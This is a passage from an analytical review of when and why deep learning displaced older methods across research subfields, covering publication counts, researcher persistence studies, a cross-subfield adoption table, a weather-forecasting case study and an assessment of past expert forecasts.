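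In 2018, deep learning made up only 2.6% of papers in technology (which includes computer science), 1.02% in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences and biomedicine. But the share in the life sciences grew by 47% in the last year, compared with 18% in technology. In 1990, about 70% of the life-science papers that used these methods appeared in outlets that also counted as computer science. By 2018 only about 20% did, as biologists had begun to publish such work in their own journals.

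The number of papers found depends heavily on the search terms. A search for "deep learning" alone finds 15,085 documents, and adding "neural network" raises the number to 219,782. The broader search includes work on shallow networks of the kind that stalled in the 1990s, as well as some papers about biological neurons. It also shows an earlier boom, with growth of about 10% a year around 2005 that faded by 2010. Searching only for "deep learning" misses papers that use "convolutional network" instead.

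The most recent large count, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), is broader because it covers all artificial intelligence (AI) methods. It uses 227 million works published from 1960 to 2024. In 2024, AI methods appeared in 10.7% of the physical science and engineering works that reported any method. The share was 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Among individual fields, it ranged from 23.5% in computer science to below 1% in education, with neuroscience at 10%. Outside the physical sciences and engineering, rapid growth began only around 2016, by which time image recognition had already switched to deep learning.

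### Mentioning a method and using it

Most counts of papers search for terms, and a paper may mention a method without using it. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the number of papers in the *Nature* journals that refer to AI grew more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025. That total includes both papers that apply AI and papers that study its effects on schools or jobs.

To identify papers that use AI, Castro-Torres and colleagues had a language model copy out the sentences of each abstract that describe the study's methods, list the methods, and mark each as AI or not. Against 911 abstracts that people had coded by hand, 83% of the papers the model marked as using AI did use it, and the model found 96% of all the papers that used it. In the physical and social sciences, a plain word search consistently gave higher shares of AI papers than this procedure.

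An abstract can also omit a method used in the study. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran the same test on the methods sections of 347,522 articles from one journal, *PLOS ONE*.

| Articles reporting AI methods | Judged from the abstract | Judged from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 2020–2024 | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| All years | 2.1% | 7.6% |

The full texts give much higher shares, although nobody checked how many of the extra cases were false positives. Between the two periods, the use of AI roughly quadrupled when measured by abstracts but little more than doubled when measured by full texts. Part of the growth measured by abstracts therefore probably comes from researchers naming methods there that they would once have left in the methods section.

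Researchers who adopt a new method do not necessarily give up the old one. Between a third and a half of the works that used AI also reported linear models, which include ordinary regression. *From inference to prediction* (2026), which covers scientific literature from 1990 to 2025, found logistic regression in 11% of papers and deep learning in 4%. In most of science, deep learning was added to older methods, so its rising share of papers is poor evidence that it replaced them.

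### Converts and newcomers

The share of researchers using neural networks can also rise without anyone changing methods. Suppose 50 of a field's 1,000 researchers use neural networks, and 3,000 newcomers join over the next five years, 2,750 of whom use them. The share rises from 5% to 70% even if all the original researchers keep their methods.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers published at 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. After 2015, the number of papers grew faster in vision, language, machine learning, search and general AI, and the number of authors rose with it. In language research, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) counts 17,829 people who published at the field's main venues in 2022, up from 715 in 1980. The number of first-time authors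 grew exponentially from the mid-2010s. Most of the teams that entered neural networks in the 2013 ImageNet contest were also new to the task.

Li and colleagues also mapped the papers by the similarity of their texts. The five subfields formed separate clusters in 2000–2009 but had largely merged by 2020–2024. This is consistent with vision and language researchers having adopted the same networks, but the map doesn't show whether the researchers were the same people as before.

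### Following 5,359 researchers

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) identified all 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time, and tracked their papers there until 2022. On average, these researchers had been publishing for more than ten years when deep learning took off.

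Very few researchers in the group moved right away. Deep learning researchers founded a third conference, ICLR, in 2013. That year 65 members of the group, or 1.2%, submitted papers to it, but they wrote or co-wrote 77% of the papers it accepted.

For the remaining researchers, Bao and Li measured how much each person's work changed. Their persistence score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the text of a researcher's papers in one year resembles the text of their earlier papers. Because differences in length make texts look less similar, the program compares equal numbers of papers. If a researcher has two new papers and twelve old ones, it draws two of the old ones at random, compares them with the new pair, repeats this 1,000 times and averages the results.

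They then estimated how persistence went together with impact, meaning the average citation rank of a researcher's papers among all papers at the same conference that year, also from 0 to 100:

impact_it = β₁ · P_it + β₂ · P_it · after_t + controls + α_i + γ_t + ε_it

P_it is the persistence of researcher i in year t, and after_t is 1 in the deep learning years and 0 before them. α_i is a constant for each researcher, so the equation compares researchers with themselves in other years, not with more talented colleagues. γ_t is a constant for each year, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The controls are the researcher's impact in the previous year and the number, citation rank and familiarity of the co-authors.

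| Ten more points of persistence went with | Citation rank | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | no measurable change | 0.23 more |
| In the deep learning years | 1.8 points lower | 0.28 more |

Researchers who stuck to their subject faced no citation penalty before 2013, but they did afterwards. The standard error implies a penalty of anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, these researchers published more papers. Impact rose most for people whose new work overlapped with their old work by 25% to 50%, not for those who changed subject completely.

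The penalty for persistence is small. A researcher with a persistence of 40 instead of 60 would move from about the 50th percentile of impact to the 54th. The full model explains about 3% of the variation in impact and persistence alone explains 0.4%, so persistence is almost no help in predicting how any one person fared. Comparisons between different people give far larger numbers. According to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, natural scientists who adopt AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times the citations. Much of that gap may come from differences in the kind of scientist who adopts AI, which Bao and Li's constants remove.

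### Who was slow to change

Bao and Li conclude that previously successful researchers and old teams adapted more slowly, which they call a rigidity penalty. Their second regression, which has persistence as the outcome, supports this more for productive researchers than for highly cited ones. Each additional paper in the previous year went with 3.2 more points of persistence, while a researcher at the 90th percentile of prior citation rank would be only 1.2 points more persistent than one at the 10th. Teams counted as old if their members had often published together, and each additional earlier joint paper went with 2 more points. Impact barely declined with the years since a researcher's first paper, and output rose, so age was not the obstacle suggested by the saying that science advances one funeral at a time.

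That regression doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it pools all the years and has no separate term for the period after 2013. It shows that productive people and settled teams changed subject less in general, and they may have done the same in 2006. Persistence also measures how far researchers moved from their own past work, whatever that work was. A researcher who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would count as rigid, while a statistician who moved from one non-neural method to another would count as adaptable. Heavily cited pioneers who persisted would make the penalty look smaller than it was for everyone else.

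The main regression also leaves out about half of the group. It covers 2,739 researchers, and a persistence score requires papers in at least two different years. Anyone who published at ICML or NeurIPS before 2013 and never again has no score afterwards. If those people left because the conferences stopped accepting work that used their methods, the estimate misses the most severe harm from not switching. Bao and Li could not check this because they had no record of rejected papers.

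Bao and Li chose ICML and NeurIPS because these conferences changed early. Six traditional topics declined there before they declined in a comparison set of 579,973 other machine learning papers. The penalty may therefore have been weaker, or have come later, in ordinary journals. Bao and Li also concede that citations reward a fashionable topic whatever the quality of the paper, and deep learning was the fashionable topic in these years.

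### What language researchers say carried them across

Between November 2022 and May 2023, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of computer methods for text and speech, about how their field had changed. Their answers suggest why researchers switched to deep learning, which can't be learned from publication counts.

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned software. Researchers used to write their own programs, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time rebuilding other groups' methods from their papers. From 2015, free toolkits such as TensorFlow and later PyTorch made neural networks much easier to build and train, and more groups released code that ran on them. New students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months. One interviewee said, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". The toolkits also made every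 other approach relatively harder to pursue, because a researcher had to build it alone and then compete with polished systems. Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery.

Benchmarks at first discouraged work on neural networks and later encouraged it. Several interviewees said that DARPA, the US defence research agency, came to demand measurable progress every year. Some blamed this for the retreat of neural networks until about 2011, because ideas that did not quickly score well lost their funding. Others thought the scores had rightly ended techniques that people liked for their elegance. Once neural networks had the best scores, the same reliance on benchmarks drew researchers to them, since a better score was the one result that reviewers accepted without further argument.

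Career incentives also favored switching. After an important paper, many others apply its method to every available task. Interviewees considered this work easy and not very prestigious, but it was likely to succeed and it attracted citations. One joked that these papers would top a list of their own work sorted by citations. This fits Bao and Li's estimate that researchers who changed direction in the deep learning years were cited more. Another interviewee said that anyone who tried to break with the current approach would get bad reviews, and one recalled colleagues from linguistics who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

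All 26 interviewees had published at least three papers and were still active, so the interviews include no first-hand accounts from people who had left the field. Nearly all worked at Western, mostly North American, institutions. The interviews began in the month ChatGPT came out, which may have affected how people remembered earlier changes. They also don't show whether software or career considerations had more influence.

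Gururaja and colleagues checked the accounts against citations. In 2021, 46.7% of papers at the field's main venues cited the paper on BERT, Google's pretrained language model. The highest share for any other paper in any year was 27%, for the one that introduced the transformer. They point out that a paper can cite BERT without using it, so 46.7% is an upper limit on the share that used BERT. Some of the remaining papers certainly used other neural networks.

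### Industrial use

Papers are a poor guide to which methods companies use. Klinger and colleagues' data include industrial research, with Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei among the most active institutions. But Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that companies differ in how much they publish, and one of the interviewees complained that some technology companies now share nothing.

Publication records can make deep learning's adoption look earlier or later than it was. Google's web search used deep learning years before neural rankers won on a public benchmark, while Google Voice kept its older method for three years after Google's researchers published their speech results with deep networks. Paper counts probably understate the use of common business methods for tabular data more than any others, because a bank that scores loans with boosted trees has no reason to publish anything.

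## What predicted early or late switching

Deep learning first clearly beat older methods in 2011 in speech recognition, but not until 2025 on tabular data. The time from that first win to majority use varied much less, from about one to three years in the subfields where the evidence allows an estimate. The main question is therefore why the wins came when they did.

### The dates side by side

| Subfield | Competitive | Clear win | Majority | Production | Adoption lag | Fewer errors at the first win | Training data at the time |
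|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, hybrid | 2009 | 2011 | 2014 or earlier | 2012 | up to 3 years | 32% | 309 hours |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2012 | 2013 | 2013 | 1 year | 37% | 1.2 million images |
| Object detection | 2013 | 2013 | 2014 | unknown | about 1 year | 23% | a few thousand images with boxes, plus the 1.2 million above |
| Machine translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2016 | 1 year | about 25% | over 50 million words (German–English) |
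| Speech, end-to-end | 2015 | 2018 | unknown | 2019 | unknown | 16% | 12,500 hours |
| Optical flow | 2016 | 2018–2020 | unknown | unknown | unknown | up to 55% | tens of thousands of artificial image pairs |
| Search | 2018–2019 | 2019 | 2019 in one contest | 2015 | under 1 year in that contest | 38% | 367,000 queries |
| Recommendation | 2018 | no agreed date | unknown | 2016 | none to measure | none on public data | often a few hundred thousand choices |
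| Time-series forecasting | 2018 | hybrid only, 2018 | unknown | unknown | none to measure | 10% (hybrid) | 100,000 series |
| Tabular prediction | 2022 | 2025 | unknown | 2025, single projects | almost 2 years so far | about 26% | up to 10,000 rows, plus 130 million artificial tables |

The error column uses several measures. Speech and image classification have true error rates. For object detection, search and tables, the figure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the network closed. The translation figure is the drop in corrections that editors made to a neural system's output in 2015. The 23% for detection and the 25% for translation are therefore only loosely comparable.

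Several entries could easily be wrong. The majority date for hybrid speech recognizers rests on specialists' impressions. If every entry that used a network anywhere counts, object detection reached a majority in 2013, slightly before the win. The search majority comes from a contest with "deep learning" in its name. The optical flow figure is too high because it compares a 2020 network with a 2015 method. The figure for tabular data comes from a 2026 test against trees with fixed settings.

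### Raw signals, data and pretraining

Speech and photographs are raw signals, and older methods discarded much of the signal before learning began. A column of ages or blood pressures already means something, so a network has less to discover in it. This fits speech and computer vision switching first and tabular data last. It also fits Klinger and colleagues' paper counts, which show one of the steepest rises in computer vision.

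Neural networks took six to eight years longer to overtake older methods in optical flow than in image classification, although both tasks start from raw pixels. The older optical flow formula already used every pixel and needed no labels, so a network had less to improve on. How much information the older method discarded seems to be a better predictor of when a field switched than whether its data are raw.

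Table columns lack the regular structure of a photograph, which was a problem mainly for networks with assumptions about the data built into their design. TabPFN instead gets its assumptions mainly from the artificial tables it trains on, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data. The same pretraining also works for time series with light preparation of the inputs.

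**Data above the crossover size** explains the timing of the switch in translation well. Neural systems won first in languages with plenty of parallel text. Koehn and Knowles mention reports of poor neural results from LORELEI, a US defence research programme on languages with little data. Similarly, in search, neural rankers disappointed on about 250 judged queries, but later ones clearly won on a dataset with hundreds of thousands.

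The crossover, the amount of training data at which neural networks overtake older methods, is a poor predictor of when a field will switch, because researchers find it by running the comparison that shows which method wins. It also changes over time. In translation it fell from about 15 million words to about 100,000 within two years, though the two figures come from different language pairs. In speech, 24 hours of recordings were already enough for a network to beat Gaussian mixtures. On tabular data the pattern is reversed, since pretrained networks won first on small tables and still struggle above 100,000 rows.

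**Pretraining on other data** was a better predictor of when a subfield switched. Object detection, search and tabular prediction all lacked labels for their own task, and deep learning won in each after a network pretrained on other data became available. R-CNN came about a year after AlexNet and reused its design and training images. BERT won in search within months of its release. In tabular prediction, a clear win came about three years after the first TabPFN.

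Deep learning did not always need pretraining to displace older methods. Pretraining added little to speech recognition once labelled data were plentiful, and AlexNet started from random weights. Pretraining has also not always been enough. Time-series forecasting has had pretrained models since 2023, but they still don't consistently outperform ARIMA.

The kind of pretraining matters too. Rezaee cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who removed the language model from three well-known time-series forecasters. The much smaller models that remained did as well or better, with up to a thousand times less training and running time, so pretraining on text evidently did not help those forecasts. Rezaee also cites tests by Bordt and colleagues that could not rule out memorized benchmark data as the reason for some of language models' strong results on small tables. Rezaee's review concludes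 that language models have not generally replaced specialised ones, but one person selected its papers, so these experiments deserve more weight than that conclusion. People also apply the label "usable pretraining" in hindsight. In 2017 few could have said whether a network trained to fill in missing words would help a search engine.

### The size of the win, the agreed score and the old system

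The table hardly supports the idea that a bigger first win brings a faster switch. Four subfields have usable figures for both the size of the win and the time to switch. Image classification, translation and detection had first wins of 37%, 25% and 23%, and each took about a year to switch. Speech had a 32% win and may have taken three years.

Small wins seem to have been less persuasive. End-to-end speech recognition beat the older hybrid design by 16%, but hybrids were still widely used two years later. The hybrid model that won the M4 forecasting contest by 10% did not displace statistical formulas. The size of a win may stop mattering above about 20%, but that guess rests on two cases below that threshold.

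The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. R-CNN closed 37% of the gap between the older sliding templates and a perfect score, but 23% when the baseline was a system that used the same region proposals. Measuring against the weakest published baseline makes improvements look large in any subfield, as it did in the recommendation papers.

**A benchmark that the whole subfield accepted** could end arguments about whether neural networks beat older methods. Speech had Switchboard, image classification had ImageNet, and translation had WMT. Recommendation had no shared test, so weak claims survived for years. In search, researchers chose their own baselines on an old collection until the first NIST contest largely settled whether neural networks were better.

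Forecasting is a counterexample because its strict public contests mostly showed that formulas, combinations of formulas and trees held up well. An accepted benchmark seems to speed the move to whichever method is ahead, as language researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues also suggested. Adoption lags are easiest to measure in subfields with yearly contests, so other subfields may have switched just as fast without anyone recording it.

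**Fit with the existing system** probably brought forward the first production use, because groups could try a network with less work, but it did not determine whether a subfield switched fully. Speech groups kept everything except the Gaussian mixtures, R-CNN kept an existing program for proposing regions, and BERT reordered the results of a BM25 search. But AlexNet replaced the whole pipeline, and image classification switched faster than speech. Neural translation also started over, and its switch took a year. Before that, networks had been used inside phrase-based systems for about eight years without displacing them. The speech hybrids of the 1990s did not displace the older method either, though they fitted existing systems as well as those of 2011 did.

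### Hardware, software and the bitter lesson

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Its main example is deep learning, which lost out at first. Researchers had invented back-propagation several times by 1988 and used it to train convolutional networks by 1989, but the field broadly accepted deep networks only about three decades after most of the pieces existed.

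Hooker argues that hardware delayed the switch to neural networks. Ordinary processors handle varied instructions well, but all their data pass through one narrow channel from memory. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which overloads that channel. Graphics chips, designed for games and animation, perform many simple operations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Software also favored older methods. Until the mid-1990s, students of artificial intelligence mostly learned LISP and Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for networks.

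The subfield histories support this as an explanation of why nobody switched before about 2010. Without a graphics card, Dahl and colleagues would have needed months to train their speech network. It explains much less about the order of switching afterwards, because every subfield could buy the same cards. Image classification switched before the popular toolkits of 2015 existed, while deep learning did not clearly win on tables until those toolkits had been available for a decade. Each of the two TabICLv2 models took about 25 days to train on one graphics processor in 2026, whereas Google used 576 processor-days on a single translation model in 2016. The comparison is rough because the older chips were many times slower, but in 2016 researchers working on tables probably lacked the idea behind the TabICLv2 models more than the computing power.

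Hooker concedes that it is hard to test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so the best evidence is indirect. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional ones, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new chip typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips specialised for transformers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for chips that are still being planned creates a market for them. The table includes only ideas for which suitable hardware eventually became available.

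Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the specialised one. His examples include chess, Go, speech and vision. In the 1970s, statistical systems using hidden Markov models beat speech recognizers built on knowledge about words and the vocal tract. The statistical approach that deep learning later replaced in speech had therefore itself displaced a more specialised one.

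Sutton's claim gets the direction of change right for speech, image classification and translation, where hand-built features and grammatical rules gave way. But he gives no dates, saying only that the extra computing becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. Simple formulas remain competitive in forecasting, and a supporter of the claim can always say that the long run has not arrived there yet. The claim is therefore hard to refute and of little use for predicting whether a field would switch in 2012 or 2025.

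Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, objects that deep learning still depends on human design. People designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture, and they now put their effort into network designs, training sets and labels. Brooks would also count the total cost, including electricity and budgets too large for universities. Optical flow supports Brooks, since networks overtook the older methods after adopting steps from them. Tables do too, because the newest networks for them start with little information about any particular column but learn from artificial tables that people designed, so human knowledge about tables moved into the training data.

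In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus objected that Sutton's examples come from closed-ended problems such as games, object classification and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. This objection is weaker now that general language models lead the yearly translation contest, since translation depends on general knowledge of the world.

### No win to adopt, or slow to adopt one?

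Search switched to deep learning eight years after speech, apparently because the evidence came late rather than because researchers resisted. Before 2019, neural rankers had shown no reliable gain over a tuned BM25 with RM3 on public data. Once they did, most entries in the next contest were neural. Analysts who kept their boosted trees in 2022 were also following the evidence, because the largest comparisons still favoured trees or found little difference. Most forecasters still have no deep learning method with a settled advantage over older ones.

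End-to-end speech recognition is the clearest case of slow adoption after a new method outperformed the old one. The gain was modest, and the old method already used neural networks. In tabular prediction, pretrained networks outperformed older methods on small tables almost two years ago, but nobody has shown that a majority of users have switched. Some of that delay is practical, because pretrained networks are still too slow for jobs such as checking card payments.

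Companies adopted deep networks for recommendation before the networks had publicly beaten older methods, the reverse of the usual order. YouTube had them in production by 2016, while academic networks were still losing to simple methods. Companies had much richer data, however, and may well have had private wins that nobody else could check.

Different factors seem to have predicted when deep learning first beat the older methods in a subfield and how long the subfield then took to switch. The date of the first win was associated with what information the older methods failed to use, and with whether labels or a substitute for them existed. The lag before switching was associated with whether the subfield had an agreed score, whether the gain was hard to dismiss, and how much computation the new model needed to run. This division is partly a guess, because only four subfields have a well-supported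 estimate of the lag.

### A test on weather forecasting

The patterns above come from ten cases, so they should be tested on a case outside that set. Weather forecasting is a demanding test because its established method, numerical weather prediction, is not a learned model. It estimates the current state of the atmosphere, then solves the equations for air, heat and moisture step by step on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs the leading system.

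In 2020 the signs for deep learning in weather forecasting were mixed. The field had ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, in one consistent format from 1979. Forecasters everywhere accepted the same scores, such as the average error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which traces the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. A neural network could start from the same estimate of the atmosphere as the physical model, so it would fit into the existing system. But the physical model already used the right equations, as the older methods did in optical flow and 3D reconstruction, and its forecasts improved every year. Based on the ten cases, it would have been reasonable to predict that deep learning would win late and then quickly come into use alongside the old system.

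The first competitive result came in February 2022, when *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) reported errors comparable to those of the US and European physical models at a coarse resolution of one degree, or about 110 kilometres at the equator. The comparison used ERA5 starting conditions, which are not available in time for a live forecast.

Ten months later, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) clearly beat ECMWF's best single forecast, with better results on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. On the 500-hectopascal field, its error was 7% to 14% lower. The network has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on 39 years of ERA5. That is only about 57,000 snapshots six hours apart, but each holds 235 million numbers. The network predicts the state six hours ahead from the two latest states, then feeds its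 prediction back in as input, taking 40 such steps to produce a ten-day forecast.

The test was much fairer than the typical comparison in search or recommendation. Lam and colleagues picked starting times at which neither system had later observations than the other, and scored each system against its own estimate of what the weather had been. They also accounted for the advantage GraphCast got from training on squared error, which rewards blurry forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to bring 0 or 10 millimetres of rain to a town, a forecast of 5 has a squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 0 or 10 has an average squared error of 50. The physical model does not blur its forecasts. When Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts optimally, GraphCast still won on 88% of the targets.

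Shared benchmarks helped in weather forecasting too. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) used forecasts that ECMWF had made with its physical model from ERA5 starting conditions, which allowed a like-for-like comparison with neural networks. That physical model was an older, lower-resolution version, and the operational one would probably have done better, so a benchmark needs forecasts from both.

ECMWF moved quickly, going from a first prototype in early 2023 to live experimental forecasts that October (Chantry, 2026). On 25 February 2025, 26 months after GraphCast, ECMWF (2025) announced that its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), was operational alongside its physical model. An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed on 1 July 2025. The US weather agency, NOAA, has since deployed its own AI weather models. In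 initial tests, an ensemble combining AI and physical forecasts consistently outperformed either kind alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

The gains have mostly held up in daily use. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) put the reduction in medium-range errors at 5% to 15%. The network places tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to make them too weak. *AIFS* (2024) reported that the physical model was better at the 50-hectopascal level, in the lower stratosphere, which had little weight in training. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) found that the physical ensemble was more skilful at forecasting wind speed near the ground when both ensembles were checked against weather stations. In April 2025, a storm brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps. The sample forecasts from both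 ensembles were too low, and the network's seemed to fall further short. The network's grid spacing was about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physical model.

This switch is only partial, because AIFS starts each forecast from the physical system's analysis, which combines a previous short forecast with some 60 million observations. The ERA5 training data also come from an older version of the physical model, much as Gaussian recognizers labelled the speech used to train their successors. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts directly from observations, without the analysis. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead match the physical ensemble from the second week on. But Pappenberger (2026), in *Strengthening our Earth system approach*, says that ECMWF does not aim to replace physical modelling.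 Nobody has counted how many of the world's forecasts now come from networks.

Weather forecasting fit the pattern from the other subfields reasonably well. The win came late, ten years after AlexNet, and production use followed soon after, alongside the old system. The size of the win fit badly, since a reduction of 7% to 14% is below the level at which other subfields switched quickly. The likely reason is a factor missing from the seven candidates, the computing needed to run the finished model. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the physical model takes around an hour on a supercomputer. ECMWF estimates that its own network uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast, so running it beside the physical model takes almost no extra computing. On tables, trees need far less computing to run than pretrained networks, which may be holding the networks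 back.

Weather forecasting is also not a fully independent test, because nobody wrote down the prediction in 2020 and "late" could mean any year from about 2016 on.

### How far ten cases can go

The subfields did not switch independently. Sutskever co-wrote both the AlexNet paper and the 2014 translation paper, and Vinyals co-wrote that translation paper and *GraphCast*. Hinton's laboratory worked on both speech and images. Subfields also borrowed methods from each other. Object detection reused weights trained for classification, and search used BERT, which is a transformer, a design that came from translation. Later subfields had more to borrow than earlier ones, and a subfield's place in this sequence may explain when it switched better than any feature of its data.

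Several of the predictors also arrived together. ImageNet supplied raw pixels, a million labels and a famous contest in the same years that graphics cards became good enough. Only a few cases separate these factors. Optical flow had raw pixels but no real labels, and forecasting had good contests that neural methods didn't win.

With only ten subfields, a predictor can look convincing by luck. Suppose five switched early and five switched late, and a predictor labels five of them early at random. It gets at least eight of the ten right in 26 of the 252 possible labelings, or about 10% of the time. Among seven independent predictors of this kind, the chance that at least one does this well is 53%.

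This list of subfields depends on hindsight, since it includes those where people noticed a switch, or at least a dispute about one. Methods that looked promising and then disappeared never had a clear win that could be dated.

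## How accurate the experts of the time were

Few researchers wrote down in advance when they expected deep learning to take over. Nine judgments made between 1995 and 2021 are specific enough to compare with what happened. Some underestimated deep learning's progress and others overestimated it. The director of Google Translate expected the switch to take about four times as long as it did, while a leading vision researcher lost a bet by expecting too much progress within a year. Three of the nine judgments, including the one at Google, were made public only after the outcome was public.

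For a forecast that names a time, a simple score is

ratio = predicted time / actual time

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio of 4 means the forecaster expected the change to take four times as long as it did, and 0.25 means it took four times as long as expected. The actual time depends on which event counts as the outcome. Some judgments name no time, so they can only be marked right or wrong.

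### Google Translate

When the first encoder-decoder papers appeared in September 2014, Hinton thought practical neural translation was at least five years away. Google announced its first neural translations two years later, so his estimate was at least 2.5 times the actual time. Hinton recalled this forecast for Lewis-Kraus's *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), a *New York Times Magazine* article about Google's project.

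The same article describes two forecasts from February 2016. Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, proposed a neural replacement for Google Translate to its director, Macduff Hughes. Hughes said they could perhaps do it in three years, and Dean said they could do it by the end of the year. By mid-November, about nine months later, the neural system was translating between English and eight other languages. The ratio of forecast to actual time was therefore 4 for Hughes and about 1.1 for Dean.

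The ratios change a lot if the forecasts were about the whole service. Google Translate covered more than a hundred languages, and in November 2016 Google planned to finish converting them by the end of 2017, 22 months after the conversation. With that end date, Hughes's ratio falls to about 1.6 and Dean's to about 0.5, which would make Dean's forecast too fast. The article doesn't make clear which goal the two had in mind.

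Hughes had reasons for caution. People at Google had tried for years, with little success, to make neural translation work at full scale, and in February the new system needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. A month later, in a direct comparison on English–French, the neural system beat the old one by seven BLEU points, more than twice what Hughes's team had gained in the previous four years. In mid-March Hughes suspended all projects on the old system. The slow forecast therefore delayed Google by about a month.

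Dean had more influence over the outcome than an ordinary forecaster. The team grew from three people to more than 30 by April. It got 2,000 extra graphics processors within ten days of deciding to ask for them, and Dean reserved some of Google's own new chips, which the engineers thought the system needed to run fast enough. His forecast of "by the end of the year" was therefore partly a decision about where to put people and machines. Dean had also been badly wrong in 1990, when he expected 64 processors to be enough for neural networks.

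### Weather forecasting

Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (April 2021) considered in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* whether neural networks could completely replace the physical weather models and the systems that feed observations into them. They thought the physical models might one day become obsolete, but that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. Keisler's network was competitive with the physical models ten months later, and GraphCast clearly beat them ten months after that.

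"Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?" (2021) said that fundamental breakthroughs were needed before deep learning could replace numerical weather models. It gave no date, so the predicted and actual timing can't be compared as a ratio. A reader in 2021 would hardly have expected deep learning to beat physical models at forecasting within two years, and it is hard to say which fundamental breakthrough made the difference, since GraphCast combined a known type of network with the existing ERA5 data. But the paper asked about replacing the whole system, and in 2026 ECMWF's operational network still starts from the physical system's analysis. The paper's caution about complete replacement has therefore held up better than its caution about forecasting.

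Other specialists were more hopeful. In October 2021 a University of Washington group gave a talk titled *Can Deep Learning Replace Current Numerical Weather Prediction Models?* (Durran, Weyn and colleagues, 2021). Six months later Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022) gave another, titled *Toward Replacing Current NWP [numerical weather prediction] with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*. Keisler's paper had come out between the two talks, though two titles are weak evidence of a change of mind.

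The later talk's opening slides describe a weakness in the physical models, which rely on approximations for clouds, rain and the effects of the Earth's surface. Modellers can judge these approximations only by how well they work. A network trained on past weather had a chance to improve on them.

The 2023 review *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* reports that experts commonly thought forecasting several days ahead was too hard for deep learning and that physical models were too strong to beat. By the time it appeared, ECMWF was running four neural models developed elsewhere. The review describes general opinion in retrospect, and surveys in another field suggest that researchers can be poor judges of what their colleagues think.

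### The gelato bet

On 23 September 2014, the vision researcher Alexei Efros bet Jitendra Malik, one of the researchers behind R-CNN, that within a year some method would match R-CNN at detecting objects on PASCAL VOC without any extra human labels. The stake was a two-scoop gelato. Efros (2023) explained his reasoning in the talk *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!* Pretraining on ImageNet had helped R-CNN a great deal, although ImageNet and PASCAL use very different labels, so he wondered whether the improvement came from the extra pictures and the labels hardly mattered.

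In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled pictures by solving a puzzle whose answer is in the picture. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos* (2015) used 1.5 million pairs of image patches from video and raised detection scores on PASCAL VOC 2012 from 44% to 46.2%, still far below R-CNN. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) used a different puzzle in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They cut two neighbouring patches from a photograph and trained a network to identify which of eight positions the second had relative to the first. The network got about 40% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They then fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC 2007.

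| Pretraining | Network similar to R-CNN's | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| Patch puzzle, no labels | 46.3% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet labels | 54.2% (R-CNN) | 68.6% |

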